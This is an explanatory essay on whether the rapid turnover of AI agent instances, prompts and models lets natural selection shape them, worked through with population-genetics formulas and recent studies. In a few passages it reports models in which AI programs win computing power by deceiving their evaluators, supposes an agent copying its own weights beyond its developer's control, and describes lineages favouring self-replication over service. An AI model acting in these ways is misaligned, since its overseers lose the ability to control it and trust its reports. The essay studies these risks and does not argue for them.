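# Fast turnover among deployed AI agents, scaffolds and fine-tuned models, and whether it lets natural selection work

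## What selection needs, and what a deployed AI agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. When someone gives an agent a task, a server starts a running copy of the model, called an instance, which ends when the task does. Companies start and stop enormous numbers of instances every day. The prompts, programs and specially trained models behind them last longer, but people copy, edit and drop those too, within days or months. In natural selection, a trait becomes common because individuals that have it leave more descendants that also have it. Several researchers have argued that natural selection will shape AI systems as it shaped living things, but much faster, because AI systems replace one another so quickly.

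The argument about speed comes from Hendrycks (2023), who wrote in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the number of generations matters, not the absolute time. Several AI generations could pass within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime, leaving ample time for evolution to reshape the AI population. These figures come from a scenario Hendrycks labels hypothetical, in which AI systems already build their own successors by copying and editing their code, up to thousands of times an hour. A million generations in eighty years is one every 42 minutes, and a billion is one every two and a half seconds. No developer releases successive models that fast. Chats and agent tasks do begin and end at that rate, however, so readers could mistake the figures for a description of the agents people use now.

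Hendrycks builds his argument about speed on the premise that natural selection does not require biology. Ideas and web browsers can also evolve if they meet three conditions set out by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: variation, inheritance and differences in how widely variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will vary because armies, companies and private users will want different ones, and that the more useful agents will spread more widely because people will copy and imitate them. He calls inheritance "retention" and counts any similarity between one version and the next, even without copying or reproduction. Even a model trained from scratch meets this condition, since its developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. In his view, rapid development doesn't weaken retention, because each version still resembles the one just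 before it and there are simply more versions in a year. He concludes that selection is assured and that only its intensity is uncertain.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, researchers warned in *PNAS* in April 2026 that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. M. Boudry thought they had overstated how near the danger was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even AI breeding under human control can go wrong.

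### Lewontin's conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) gave three general conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and individuals that contribute many offspring to the next generation tend to have offspring that do the same. Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, so cultural transmission would serve as well as genes, and the conditions do not exclude prompts or computer programs. Selection does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster than the other.

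Lewontin's more exact 1985 wording of the heredity condition, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, is that offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. The comparison matters because in a population whose members are all alike, offspring resemble everyone else as much as they resemble their parents, and selection has nothing to spread. The chapter also mentions a trait that helps its bearers but is not passed on. However much the trait helps them, selection on it does not change later generations.

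Hendrycks's weaker condition comes from the Price equation, a respected formula that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to differences in the number of descendants and a part due to descendants differing from their ancestors. The equation does not refer to copying, but it does require a relation that links particular ancestors to particular descendants, and it does not guarantee that anything will change. The textbook chapter gives a toy example with two large and two small individuals. The large ones leave more offspring, and offspring tend to resemble their parents, but a large parent sometimes has a small child, and the next generation again has two large and two small members. So a weak resemblance between versions may satisfy the condition and still produce no evolution.

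Where heredity is strong, short generations have the effect Hendrycks expects. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA, with occasional mistakes. With a substance present that hampered copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA grows about 40,000-fold in an hour.

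Lewontin compares this with an earlier stage in the origin of life, when complex molecules formed in the water through ordinary chemical reactions. New molecules kept appearing, but the existing ones passed no information to them. Without heredity there was, in Lewontin's words, "no possibility of natural selection". A faster reaction would have made more molecules per minute, but selection would still have been impossible.

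### The layers of one agent

Whether deployed agents are more like the copied RNA or the molecules before it depends on which part of an agent one looks at. An agent that answers an online shop's customers, for example, consists of several parts that different people make at different times and replace for different reasons.

| Layer | What it is | How it begins | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A trained model; its weights are the numbers that training sets | A developer trains it, often for weeks or months | The provider withdraws it, or the last people who hold a copy stop running it |
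| Fine-tuned model | A version of the base model for a narrower use | Someone trains the base model further on a smaller set of data | Its owner deletes it or switches to another model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's message | A person or another model writes it, often by editing an older one | A new text takes its place |
| Scaffold | The program around the model that supplies tools, memory and a loop of steps | Programmers write it or adapt an existing one | Its users move to a newer release or a different program |
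| Skill | A reusable file of instructions, sometimes with code, for one kind of task | A person or an agent writes it or copies it from elsewhere | Someone removes or overwrites it, or agents stop loading it |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The agent or its scaffold saves them during work | A user or a program deletes or overwrites them |
| Instance | One running copy at work on one task or conversation | A server runs the weights on the prompt and the user's message | The work ends |

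Not every agent has every layer. The shop might use a base model without fine-tuning and give its agent no memory of past customers. But every agent has a model and an instance, and ordinary use of the instance leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a customer spends an hour teaching the agent about an unusual delivery problem, that information can reach another customer only by some other route, such as a saved note, an edited prompt or a later round of training.

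The layers also change on different schedules. A shop can rewrite its system prompt without changing the model, and when the provider withdraws the model, the shop can use the same prompt with the successor. Thousands of companies' agents may use one base model, each with its own prompt. AI agents therefore have at least seven turnover rates.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, give regulators a similar list of things that may persist and be passed on: prompts, memories, adapters (small add-on sets of weights that fine-tuning can produce), tools, code and policies. They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for them. They also point to a recent system, Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. The upper layers of such a system can change several times before the instance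 ends, so the table's column of endings describes only the usual arrangement.

### Turnover and generations

Turnover is the rate at which things replace one another. A generation is one step from parent to offspring in which something heritable passes on. Every new animal has parents, so a biologist who knows how fast mice are born and die knows roughly how fast mouse generations pass. Software can be replaced quickly without any generations passing.

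Suppose the shop's agent handles a million chats in one day, all from the same model with the same system prompt and no memory. The chats vary because customers ask different things and because the model's word choice is partly random. Some go well and others badly. But every chat starts from the same weights and prompt, regardless of how earlier chats went. Because no chat inherits anything from an earlier one, the million chats replace one another without forming generations.

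Even if the model and prompt count as the parent of the shop's million chats, the chats are all siblings in one generation, with the same inheritance and no offspring. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) defines reproduction as a process in which specific earlier individuals play the main causal role in producing a new individual of the same kind. Godfrey-Smith contrasts this with the making of artifacts and with the appearance of individuals that have no definite parents. A chat is of the same kind as earlier chats, but none of them produced it, and resembling them doesn't make it their descendant. On Richard Dawkins's account of genes, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), copies of a gene form a tree of descent and are more than a class of unrelated look-alikes.

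Hendrycks could agree about this case. Even the lenient standard of retention requires people or AI systems to develop each generation by copying, learning from or being influenced by earlier ones, which doesn't happen with the shop's chats. The error arises only when someone combines the fast turnover of one layer, the instance, with the inheritance of another, such as the model.

A small change would give the shop real generations. It could keep twenty versions of its prompt, drop the ones that lose money and replace each with an altered copy of a prompt that earns well. Each new prompt would then have a parent prompt. The chats still wouldn't descend from one another, but the shop would use them as trials to compare the prompts.

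*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes almost exactly this setup. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, each answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. The model received the prompt, the problem and a tool for submitting the answer. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the payment rules or how they had done. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt for a new agent. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged agents for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because prompts that led to short answers also led to wrong ones, and wrong answers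 were not fined.

This took very little replacement. In the accuracy market, an average of 0.74 agents went bankrupt per round, or fewer than nineteen in a whole run, so the newcomers would not have filled the twenty places even once. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations without payments, in which they removed two agents per round at random and copied prompts from randomly chosen parents. Turnover in these populations was more than twice as fast, and accuracy went from 38% to 67%. Over ten runs that change could not be distinguished from chance, though the upward trend may mean that the model tends to write more elaborate prompts whenever it rewrites one. Over the whole experiment, the agents made 15,000 attempts at problems using 1,751 prompts, but no line of descent could take more than one step per round, so counting attempts as generations would greatly overstate the pace of evolution.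 The experimenters wrote the copying rule themselves, so the result bears on what happens under such a rule but not on how many deployed agents are subject to one.

The choice of unit can greatly change the number of generations, as Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a mathematical model of humans and AI systems that affect each other's growth. They treat the instance as the individual and define it as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. But a generation in their model is a full cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation. Over eighty years, the same cycles give 80 to 320 generations. The lowest figure in Hendrycks's range, a million, is about three thousand times the higher of these. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI reported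 running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem in September 2026. If those agents shared one model, they were 10,000 individuals of a single generation. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), matches offspring in biology with modified models or agents, so starting another copy of an unmodified one would add nothing to the count.

Hendrycks was writing about future systems that redesign themselves, and Lo and Zhao chose a cycle that suits today's large developers, so their figures don't conflict. Prompts, skills and fine-tuned models probably fall somewhere between the two. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will at first decide which of them multiply, by allotting computing power.

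Rana and Singh propose that regulators ask whether any given AI system can "become a lineage". For an agent with seven layers, regulators would have to ask this about each layer, and the question has two parts. The first is how many new variants of the layer, or versions that differ from the others of their kind, appear in a day, a month or a year. The second is what passes from one variant to the next that makes the later one resemble its own parent more than the other variants.

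## How population size, generation time and inheritance set the pace of selection

Population genetics, the mathematical study of how variants spread, has formulas for the pace of selection. The pace depends on how much better one variant does than another, how much of that difference its offspring inherit, how many individuals there are, and how long a generation lasts. The argument from fast turnover addresses only the last two, and the formulas show that these have little effect without the first two.

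### The Price equation

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the Price equation, the source of Hendrycks's condition of retention, in this form:

ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the trait, expressed as a number, and E means the average over all parents, so ΔE(z) is the change in the average trait from parents to offspring. A parent's fitness, w, is its share of the offspring generation divided by its share of the parent generation, which makes the average fitness 1. Δz is the change in the trait from a parent to the average of its own offspring. The covariance of fitness and trait, Cov(w, z), is positive when parents with high values of the trait leave more offspring and negative when they leave fewer. Gardner calls it the selection term. The transmission term, E(wΔz), is the average of Δz over all parents, weighted by fitness.

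Suppose the online shop tries four versions of its system prompt, and they solve 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of customers' problems, an average of 75%. The shop drops the worst prompt, keeps the middle two and runs two copies of the best, so the fitnesses are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The selection term is the average of w times z minus the product of the two averages, or 82.5 − 75 = 7.5 percentage points. If the copies work as well as their parents, the transmission term is zero and the average rises to 82.5%. If somebody also edits every prompt and each edit lowers its success rate by two percentage points, the transmission term is −2 and the average rises only to 80.5%.

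Now suppose the shop has a new writer produce each successor without seeing the old prompts, and prompts written this way solve 75% of problems on average. The selection term is still 7.5, because good prompts still get more successors. But the best prompt's two successors are on average 15 points worse than it was, and the transmission term is −7.5. This cancels the selection term, so the average stays at 75%.

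The transmission term can also raise a trait without selection. The rise in accuracy among the prompts that Pilgrim and colleagues replaced at random, if real, would be an example.

Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for prompts as well as for animals. Using it to make predictions requires an assumption about how closely offspring resemble their parents.

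### Heritability

The breeder's equation adds the simplest such assumption:

R = h²S

*Predicting evolutionary responses to selection on polyandry in the wild* defines the selection differential, S, as the covariance of trait and fitness. In the shop's case, S is 7.5 points. The response, R, is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the fraction of a parent's difference from the average that its offspring inherit. Despite the exponent, h² is a single number, normally between 0 and 1.

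The equation follows from the Price equation. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version that adds the covariance of fitness with the offspring's average trait to the average difference between offspring and parents, with every parent counting equally. If each parent's offspring keep a fraction h² of its distance from the population average, the differences between offspring and parents cancel across the population and the second term is zero. The first term is then h² times S, the covariance of fitness with the parents' own trait.

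If heritability (h²) is zero, the response to selection (R) is also zero, however strong the selection. Population size and generation time don't appear in the equation, so even a billion prompts with a new generation every second would show no response.

Hendrycks, who counts any similarity between successive versions as retention, could reply that h² is rarely exactly zero. That is probably true of most things people develop by copying, and any h² above zero gives some response to selection, but the response is proportional to h². With an h² of 0.02, the shop's prompts improve by 0.15 points per generation instead of 7.5. If a generation takes two hours, that makes 1.8 points a day, while a shop that copies its prompts faithfully once a day gains 7.5. Both figures hold S constant, although in practice selection gradually uses up the differences it works on. h² also measures only how far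 the offspring of an unusually good prompt are themselves unusually good, so it can be low even if all four prompts share nine-tenths of their text and describe the same shop.

Measurement noise also lowers h². Suppose the prompts' true success rates vary with a standard deviation of five points around 75%, and the shop judges each prompt on ten chats. Chance adds noise with a standard deviation of almost 14 points, so only about 12% of the variance in measured rates reflects real differences that a copy can inherit. With a thousand chats per prompt, that share rises to 93%. Running many instances can therefore speed up selection among prompts by making it easier to pick the best ones to copy, even though the instances themselves form no generations.

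### How long a favoured variant takes to spread

Suppose inheritance is perfect and one individual in a population of N has a new variant with a selection coefficient of s, meaning that it leaves 1 + s copies per generation for every copy that its rivals leave. At the start there is one favoured copy for N − 1 others. Every generation multiplies that ratio by 1 + s. When the variant has nearly taken over, there are N − 1 favoured copies for one other, so the ratio has grown by a factor of (N − 1)², or roughly N². The number of generations t must satisfy (1 + s)^t = N². For small s the logarithm of 1 + s is about s, which gives

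t ≈ 2 ln(N)/s

where ln is the natural logarithm. Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, uses the same formula for the time a favourable mutation takes to go from one copy to all but one. With 20,000 individuals and an advantage of 10%, it comes to 198 generations.

For a million individuals and an advantage of 1%, the formula gives about 2,760 generations. How long that is depends entirely on the generation.

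| Length of a generation | Time to spread if s = 0.01 | Time to spread if s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | about 1,380 years | about 138 years |
| One day | about 7.6 years | about 9 months |
| Two hours | about 230 days | about 23 days |

For most of this time the variant is either very rare or almost universal. With s = 0.01, it takes about 920 generations to reach 1% of the population, another 920 to go from 1% to 99%, and the rest of the time to replace the last 1%. A sample of a few hundred individuals could easily miss the variant throughout the first 920 generations.

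The calculation treats growth as perfectly regular. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the time to take over that allows for chance and counts only the variants that succeed: 2(ln(sN) + 0.577)/s. For the same million individuals, the result is about 1,960 generations. The time is shorter because variants that survive their first generations have usually been lucky and multiplied faster than their advantage alone would explain.

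The table assumes that all variants have the same generation length. When they don't, Smith and colleagues show that rapid turnover can be an advantage in itself while a population has room to grow, as after a disaster that has killed most of its members. Individuals that reproduce at a rate b and die at a rate d leave b/d offspring in a lifetime, while their number grows at the rate b − d. With b at 0.2 a day and d at 0.1, each leaves two offspring and the number grows at a rate of 0.1 a day. If both rates double, each still leaves two offspring, but the number grows twice as fast. When births only balance deaths, faster turnover doesn't give this advantage, because b − d stays at zero.

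### Population size and the supply of new variants

In the formula, the time a variant takes to spread increases with the logarithm of population size. Going from a million individuals to a billion adds about 1,380 generations, because the variant has to reach more individuals. A thousandfold increase in the number of carriers takes the same number of generations whether it happens at the start or near the end.

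A large population does help produce useful variants. Selection can only spread variants that already exist. In the model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, which has no mutation, selection alone never adapts a population in which nobody has the favoured behaviour. *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives the rate at which new variants arise as N times U per generation, where N is the population size and U is the chance that a given copy contains a new variant, so doubling the population doubles the number of new variants.

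Most new variants disappear, even useful ones. A variant that begins as a single copy may leave no offspring by chance. Such random changes in frequency are called drift. Smith and colleagues explain J. B. S. Haldane's calculation, which assumes that ordinary individuals leave one offspring on average, favoured ones leave 1 + s, and the actual numbers vary at random around these averages. Let p be the probability that the line of a single favoured individual survives. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring die out, which under Haldane's assumptions happens with probability e^(−(1+s)p). Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for small s gives p ≈ 2s, so a variant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of establishing itself.

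If a useful variant with a 1% advantage arises once in ten million copies, a population of a million produces one every ten generations, and one that eventually spreads through the population every 500 generations. A population of a billion produces two that eventually spread in every generation. The thousandfold increase in population shortens the wait for such a variant from 500 generations to half a generation, but the variant takes 50% longer to spread.

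In such a large population, many useful variants spread at once and interfere with one another. Stephan studies two helpful mutations that arise in different individuals. Unless the two can recombine into one genome, the better one eventually displaces the other, and the benefit of the weaker one is lost. Above a certain rate, recombination shortens the time until a type with both mutations takes over. Prompt writers can easily recombine prompts by pasting a good passage from one into another, so the simplest models of bacteria, which leave out recombination, may underestimate how fast prompts adapt.

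Deliberate design may also raise the proportion of new variants that are useful. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) compiles 568 experiments in which researchers removed a component from a neural network design. Performance improved in 13% of them, whereas 1% to 6% of mutations are beneficial in various organisms. The comparison is shaky because researchers choose which components to test and which results to publish. The method of collection also matters, since none of the experiments that Spiro collected by hand showed an improvement, while 15.3% of those that a language model extracted did. But even if designers find useful variants ten times as often as mutation does, this shortens only the wait for a variant to appear, and the time it then takes to spread still depends on s.

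### Effective population size

The 2% chance holds when offspring numbers vary only moderately. More generally, *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the chance as 2s/σ² for large populations of constant size, where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring per individual. If a few individuals produce nearly all the offspring, σ² is very large and the same small advantage gives a much lower chance.

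If 100 of a million variants leave 10,000 copies each and the rest leave none, the next generation again has a million members, so the average number of offspring is one. The average of the squared offspring numbers is 100 × 10,000² divided by a million, or 10,000, and subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of 9,999. The effective population size is roughly the headcount divided by this variance, or about 100. The probability that two randomly chosen members of the new generation have the same parent gives the same figure. It is one in 100, as it would be in an idealised population of 100 in which everyone has the same prospects.

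If luck picks most of the 100 winners, a new variant with a 1% advantage has about one chance in 10,000 of being among them in the first round. If it is, it makes up a hundredth of the population and has about a 2.3% chance of eventually taking over. Its overall chance is therefore about 2.3 in a million, compared with one in a million for a variant with no advantage. In a population of a million with ordinary variation in offspring numbers, the same advantage makes a takeover 20,000 times as likely as it is with no advantage. *The Effect of Post-Reproductive Lifespan on the Fixation Probability of Beneficial Mutations* attributes the general rule to Motoo Kimura: the chance of success is scaled down by the ratio of effective size to headcount. As a rough guide, drift outweighs selection when the advantage, s, times the effective size is below about one. Here the product is 0.01 × 100, or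 one.

Having a million variants also no longer shortens the wait for a useful one that eventually takes over. If useful variants still arise once in ten million copies, that wait rises from 500 generations to more than four million.

Drift is fast in such a population. Even if no variant is better than any other, all members will descend from a single ancestor after about 200 generations, which is twice the effective size. With one generation a day, one line would displace all the others in under seven months, and an observer could easily mistake this for selection.

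The conclusion changes if the 100 winners won because they were better. Then their advantage is far greater than 1%, and a single round of copying may produce most of the change. The distribution of copies looks the same whether or not the winners were better. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the same winners would win again if the process started over, and whether their success comes from something their copies inherit. For example, thousands of people may copy a prompt because it is at the top of a list, rather than because of anything its copies inherit.

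### Experiments with bacteria and neural networks

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from nearly identical cells. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold before the food runs out. That growth takes about 6.6 generations, or one every three and a half hours. Each population ranges from roughly five million to 500 million cells. The experiment has run for more than 75,000 generations, which would take over 37,000 years if each generation lasted six months.

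At this pace, a mutation with a 10% advantage needs about 310 generations, or a month and a half, to spread through five million cells. Lenski and Travisano reported in 1994 that the bacteria's fitness rose quickly over roughly the first 2,000 generations and was nearly static between generations 5,000 and 10,000. Later measurements found that it was still rising, but ever more slowly. The easiest improvements come first, so the number of generations is a poor measure of how much a population will change. Rare innovations still depend on the supply of mutations. After about 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and the other eleven still had not done so many thousands of generations later.

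Unlike the shop's chats, each of the bacteria comes from one parent cell and usually inherits an exact copy of that parent's genome, including any useful mutation. Their populations are also large, and no cell can leave more than two daughters at a division, so the effective population size is in the tens of millions.

Neural networks can evolve in a similar way if someone sets up the same arrangement for them. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, ran a population of 1,000 small networks for 6,000 generations. Each network had a 100-bit genome that encoded the program code for its layers and settings. In every generation the networks learned to recognise handwritten digits and to copy genomes. Networks that recognised digits better had more offspring, and mistakes in copying their own genomes served as mutations.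 Offspring whose code would not run died. Offspring did not inherit their parents' trained weights, so each had to learn both tasks from scratch. The population still adapted, and as it did, beneficial mutations competed with one another and the mutation rate itself changed.

In a population of 1,000, a variant with a 1% advantage needs about 1,380 generations to spread, so four such variants could spread one after another in 6,000 generations. Running those generations required training several million networks, which was feasible only because the networks were tiny.

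### The count of AI generations

Lo and Zhao's figure of 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation is based on cycles of training and deployment. They measure population by computing power, so a company that doubles the computing power behind one model doubles that model's population without adding any new variants.

An individual in the model can either use some of its resources to provide a service to humans or put everything into its own replication. The heritable trait is the probability of choosing the service. Occasionally, a failure hits all the individuals in a lineage at once, because they share weights and infrastructure, and humans tend to restore those that have served them. Service therefore slows replication but makes restoration after a failure more likely. The probability of service that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth depends on how many resources the service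 uses, how often failures occur and how accurately humans choose what to restore.

Lo and Zhao derive a lower bound on the expected number of generations the best type needs to overtake a rival. The bound is ln(1/z₀) divided by the difference between the two growth rates, where z₀ is the initial ratio of the best type to the rival. If the best type starts with one individual for every million rivals and has a growth advantage of 0.01 per generation, the bound is about 1,380 generations. That is half the earlier figure of 2,760, which was the time to near-universality, because overtaking only requires reaching equal numbers. A better type's lead grows in proportion to the number of generations, while random fluctuations from the failures grow with its square root, so bad luck can hide a real advantage over a short period.

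Lo and Zhao's simulation starts with 101 types, whose probability of choosing the service ranges from 0 to 1. For 40 generations humans penalise selfish behaviour and reward service, and then both incentives end. In their three cases, the probabilities best suited to the new conditions are 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. With 50 AI generations per human one, the population's average stays at 0.87 or higher throughout the first human generation. The median time to come within 0.05 of the best type ranges from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 300 to 1,100 years at six months per generation. The approach is slow partly because selection weakens near the optimum. In the simpler model of *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, the growth a type loses is proportional to the square of its distance from the optimum, so a type half as far away loses only a quarter as much.

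Even the slowest of these adjustments could be completed more than 450 times in Hendrycks's million generations per human lifetime, but the fastest would not be completed in the 80 to 320 generations that Lo and Zhao's cycle allows in eighty years. Over 320 generations, a variant with a 1% advantage that starts as one in a million becomes about 24 in a million. It would need an advantage of about 9% per generation to take over a population of a million in that time, and about 41% to do so in 80 generations.

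Competing AI models could conceivably have advantages that large, though Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. When two types are already common, one can also overtake the other much sooner. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, serving others reduces an individual's growth by 5% and brings no reward. After fifty generations, the ratio of fully helpful to fully selfish individuals falls to about 8% of its initial value. A type that is rare or only slightly better takes longer to spread, and whether a lifetime is long enough depends on s as much as on the number of generations.

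### Fast change with loose copying

Living things copy their genes with few errors, most of them small. AI systems that design their own successors might change nearly everything at each step. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris works out what selection could achieve in that case. His model arranges all possible programs in an endless tree. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing particular successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power that humans give to those successors. A program never reappears once the process has moved past it.

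Nothing in this arrangement makes fitness rise. In Harris's simplest example, each program produces just one successor. If every successor is less fit than its parent, fitness falls towards zero, and more generations per day would make it fall sooner.

A mild remedy is to require that every program have a minimum probability, η, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. The population's long-run average growth factor then cannot fall below η times the highest fitness within reach. If η is 0.1, the guaranteed growth factor is only a tenth of that highest fitness, and average fitness may rise and fall forever.

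Harris gets a much better result from a stricter condition, η-locking. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and whose descendants are all exact copies too. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any line of programs can reach or approach. For any level of fitness slightly below that maximum, some program eventually exceeds it and leaves a locked copy, whose line then grows by more than that level in every generation. The rest of the population cannot grow so fast, because any unlocked program above the level loses at least a fraction η of its offspring to locked lines. The best locked lines therefore eventually make up almost the whole population. Without an upper limit on fitness, this is not guaranteed, because a new program with extraordinarily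 high fitness can produce enough offspring to outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even if most of those offspring are useless.

The theorem holds for any η above zero, but it does not specify how long convergence takes. A simpler calculation shows how accurate copying must be. Suppose a variant leaves 1% more offspring than its rivals, but 1% of its offspring lose the advantage. Each generation, the number of copies with the advantage is multiplied by 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999 relative to the rivals, so their share slowly shrinks. If each redesign keeps the advantage only half the time, a variant must leave more than twice as many offspring as its rivals to spread. This requirement does not depend on generation time, so it is the same whether a system redesigns itself every minute or every year.

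The loss grows when success depends on many traits at once. Harris gives a formula for a population around a peak of fitness, where every offspring differs from its parent by a random step in each trait. With ten traits, the population's long-run growth factor is about 61% of its value at the top if the steps are a tenth as wide as the peak, and less than 1% if they are as wide as the peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed that selection in such a population can favour a lower but broader peak, where altered offspring still do fairly well. Self-designing systems don't change at random as mutations do, so the percentages don't apply to them directly.

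The fitness that rises under η-locking is also only a program's success in winning computing power. In one version of the model, a program's gains from real ability and from deceiving its human evaluators add up to that success, and the population ends up with as much of both as it can reach.

Harris leaves out some common practices in software development. Programs in the model cannot merge, borrow parts from one another or learn from what happened to other lines. Developers can also restore an earlier version when a new one turns out worse, which has some of the effect of a locked copy in the model. But a locked copy keeps receiving computing power and leaving descendants, while an archived prompt has no effect on the population until somebody runs or copies it again.

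## What ends with an agent instance and what outlives it

An agent instance usually ends within minutes or hours, and most of what made it different from other instances disappears with it. A difference survives only if a person or program saves it in a form that later instances read. An archived prompt, for example, can be used again years later.

### From the prompt to the end of the task

Before a customer of the online shop types a question, a server has already loaded the model's weights into the memory of its chips. One copy usually serves many chats at once. For each chat, the server assembles a context, the text that the model works from, starting with the system prompt and the customer's question. The model uses the weights and the context to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it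 to the context and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. If the agent looks up an order with a tool, the server adds the result to the context. When the chat ends, the server frees the memory that the chat used for another one.

This process does not change the model's weights. Anthropic promises in its documentation, which Pilgrim and colleagues cite for their market experiment, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 will keep the same underlying model for its lifetime.

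The random draw makes instances behave differently without changing what they inherit. Suppose that, for a certain complaint, the model has a 60% chance of offering a refund and a 40% chance of offering a replacement. In a million such chats, the agent offers about 600,000 refunds. Even if replacements turn out much better for the shop, the agent will offer about as many refunds in the next million, because every chat starts from the same probabilities. In Lo and Zhao's model too, the heritable trait is a probability, so two individuals of the same type can act differently.

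The task is the other source of differences, and long tasks give small early differences time to grow. In the simulated world of *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents started with identical prompts, gathered energy and could reproduce once they had 150 units. Most reproduced near that minimum, while others built up much larger reserves first. Among agents that ran on the same model, these differences could only have come from random sampling and from what happened to each agent along the way, though from behaviour alone they might look like differences between cautious and bold types.

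A million instances can therefore hold a single heritable type. Heritability among them is zero, and with it the response to selection.

Maarten Boudry, the critic to whom Müller and colleagues replied, applies similar reasoning to deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings is more likely to survive and leave offspring with the same markings. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed language model gains nothing comparable from a successful lie, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether anyone believes the lie. He also quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's description of AI systems as dozens of models that start on demand "to perform ephemeral tasks" and have no lasting, unified identity. This reasoning holds for an instance that leaves nothing behind. It is weaker where one instance's success affects what later instances read, or where developers train new models on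 records of live use.

### Body cells and dead-end replicators

The human body makes about two million red blood cells every second. Each lasts about four months and cannot divide, because it has lost its nucleus. New ones come from stem cells in the bone marrow, much as new agent instances come from stored weights. Despite this turnover, natural selection cannot act among the red cells, because one that carries oxygen unusually well leaves no more successors than any other.

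Many other body cells do divide and pass on their mutations. Their lines can evolve for a time, sometimes into a cancer, but they normally end when the body dies. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins used this difference to divide replicators, things that can be copied, into two classes. A gene in a cell that gives rise to eggs or sperm is a germ-line replicator, because it could be the ancestor of an endless line of copies. A gene in a skin cell is a dead-end replicator, because cell division may copy it many times but all the copies die with the body.

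A set of weights loaded on a server resembles the gene in the skin cell. The provider may copy it to a thousand machines for a busy week, then delete most of the copies. The developer's stored copy is closer to the germ line, because the next version will come from it. An instance is more like the red blood cell, since it uses the weights but doesn't copy them.

A line of body cells usually dies with the animal, but there are exceptions. One cancer of dogs consists of tumour cells that pass from animal to animal during mating, and it has outlived the dog in which it began by thousands of years. An agent that copied its own weights to a computer beyond its developer's control could persist in a similar way. Boudry considers present AI systems fully domesticated but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because a few million generations of competition could produce something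 dangerous. Agents can also affect their successors in a much more ordinary way, by writing things down.

### What the published counts count

The largest group of agents whose size a developer has described in detail worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that solved it had on the order of 10,000 agents running at the same time. They reached the solution on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The count of 10,000 excludes agents that worked on other problems, and it doesn't show how many instances started and ended over the 88 hours.

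The number of agents also doesn't measure how many heritable types there were. All the agents ran on one internal model, and when a further trained version became available during the effort, OpenAI moved them to it. The weights changed because OpenAI trained the model further, not because some agents outperformed others. The prompts differed between groups, since OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the equations never break down and others to prove that they can. But adding a thousand agents to a group would not have added a new prompt.

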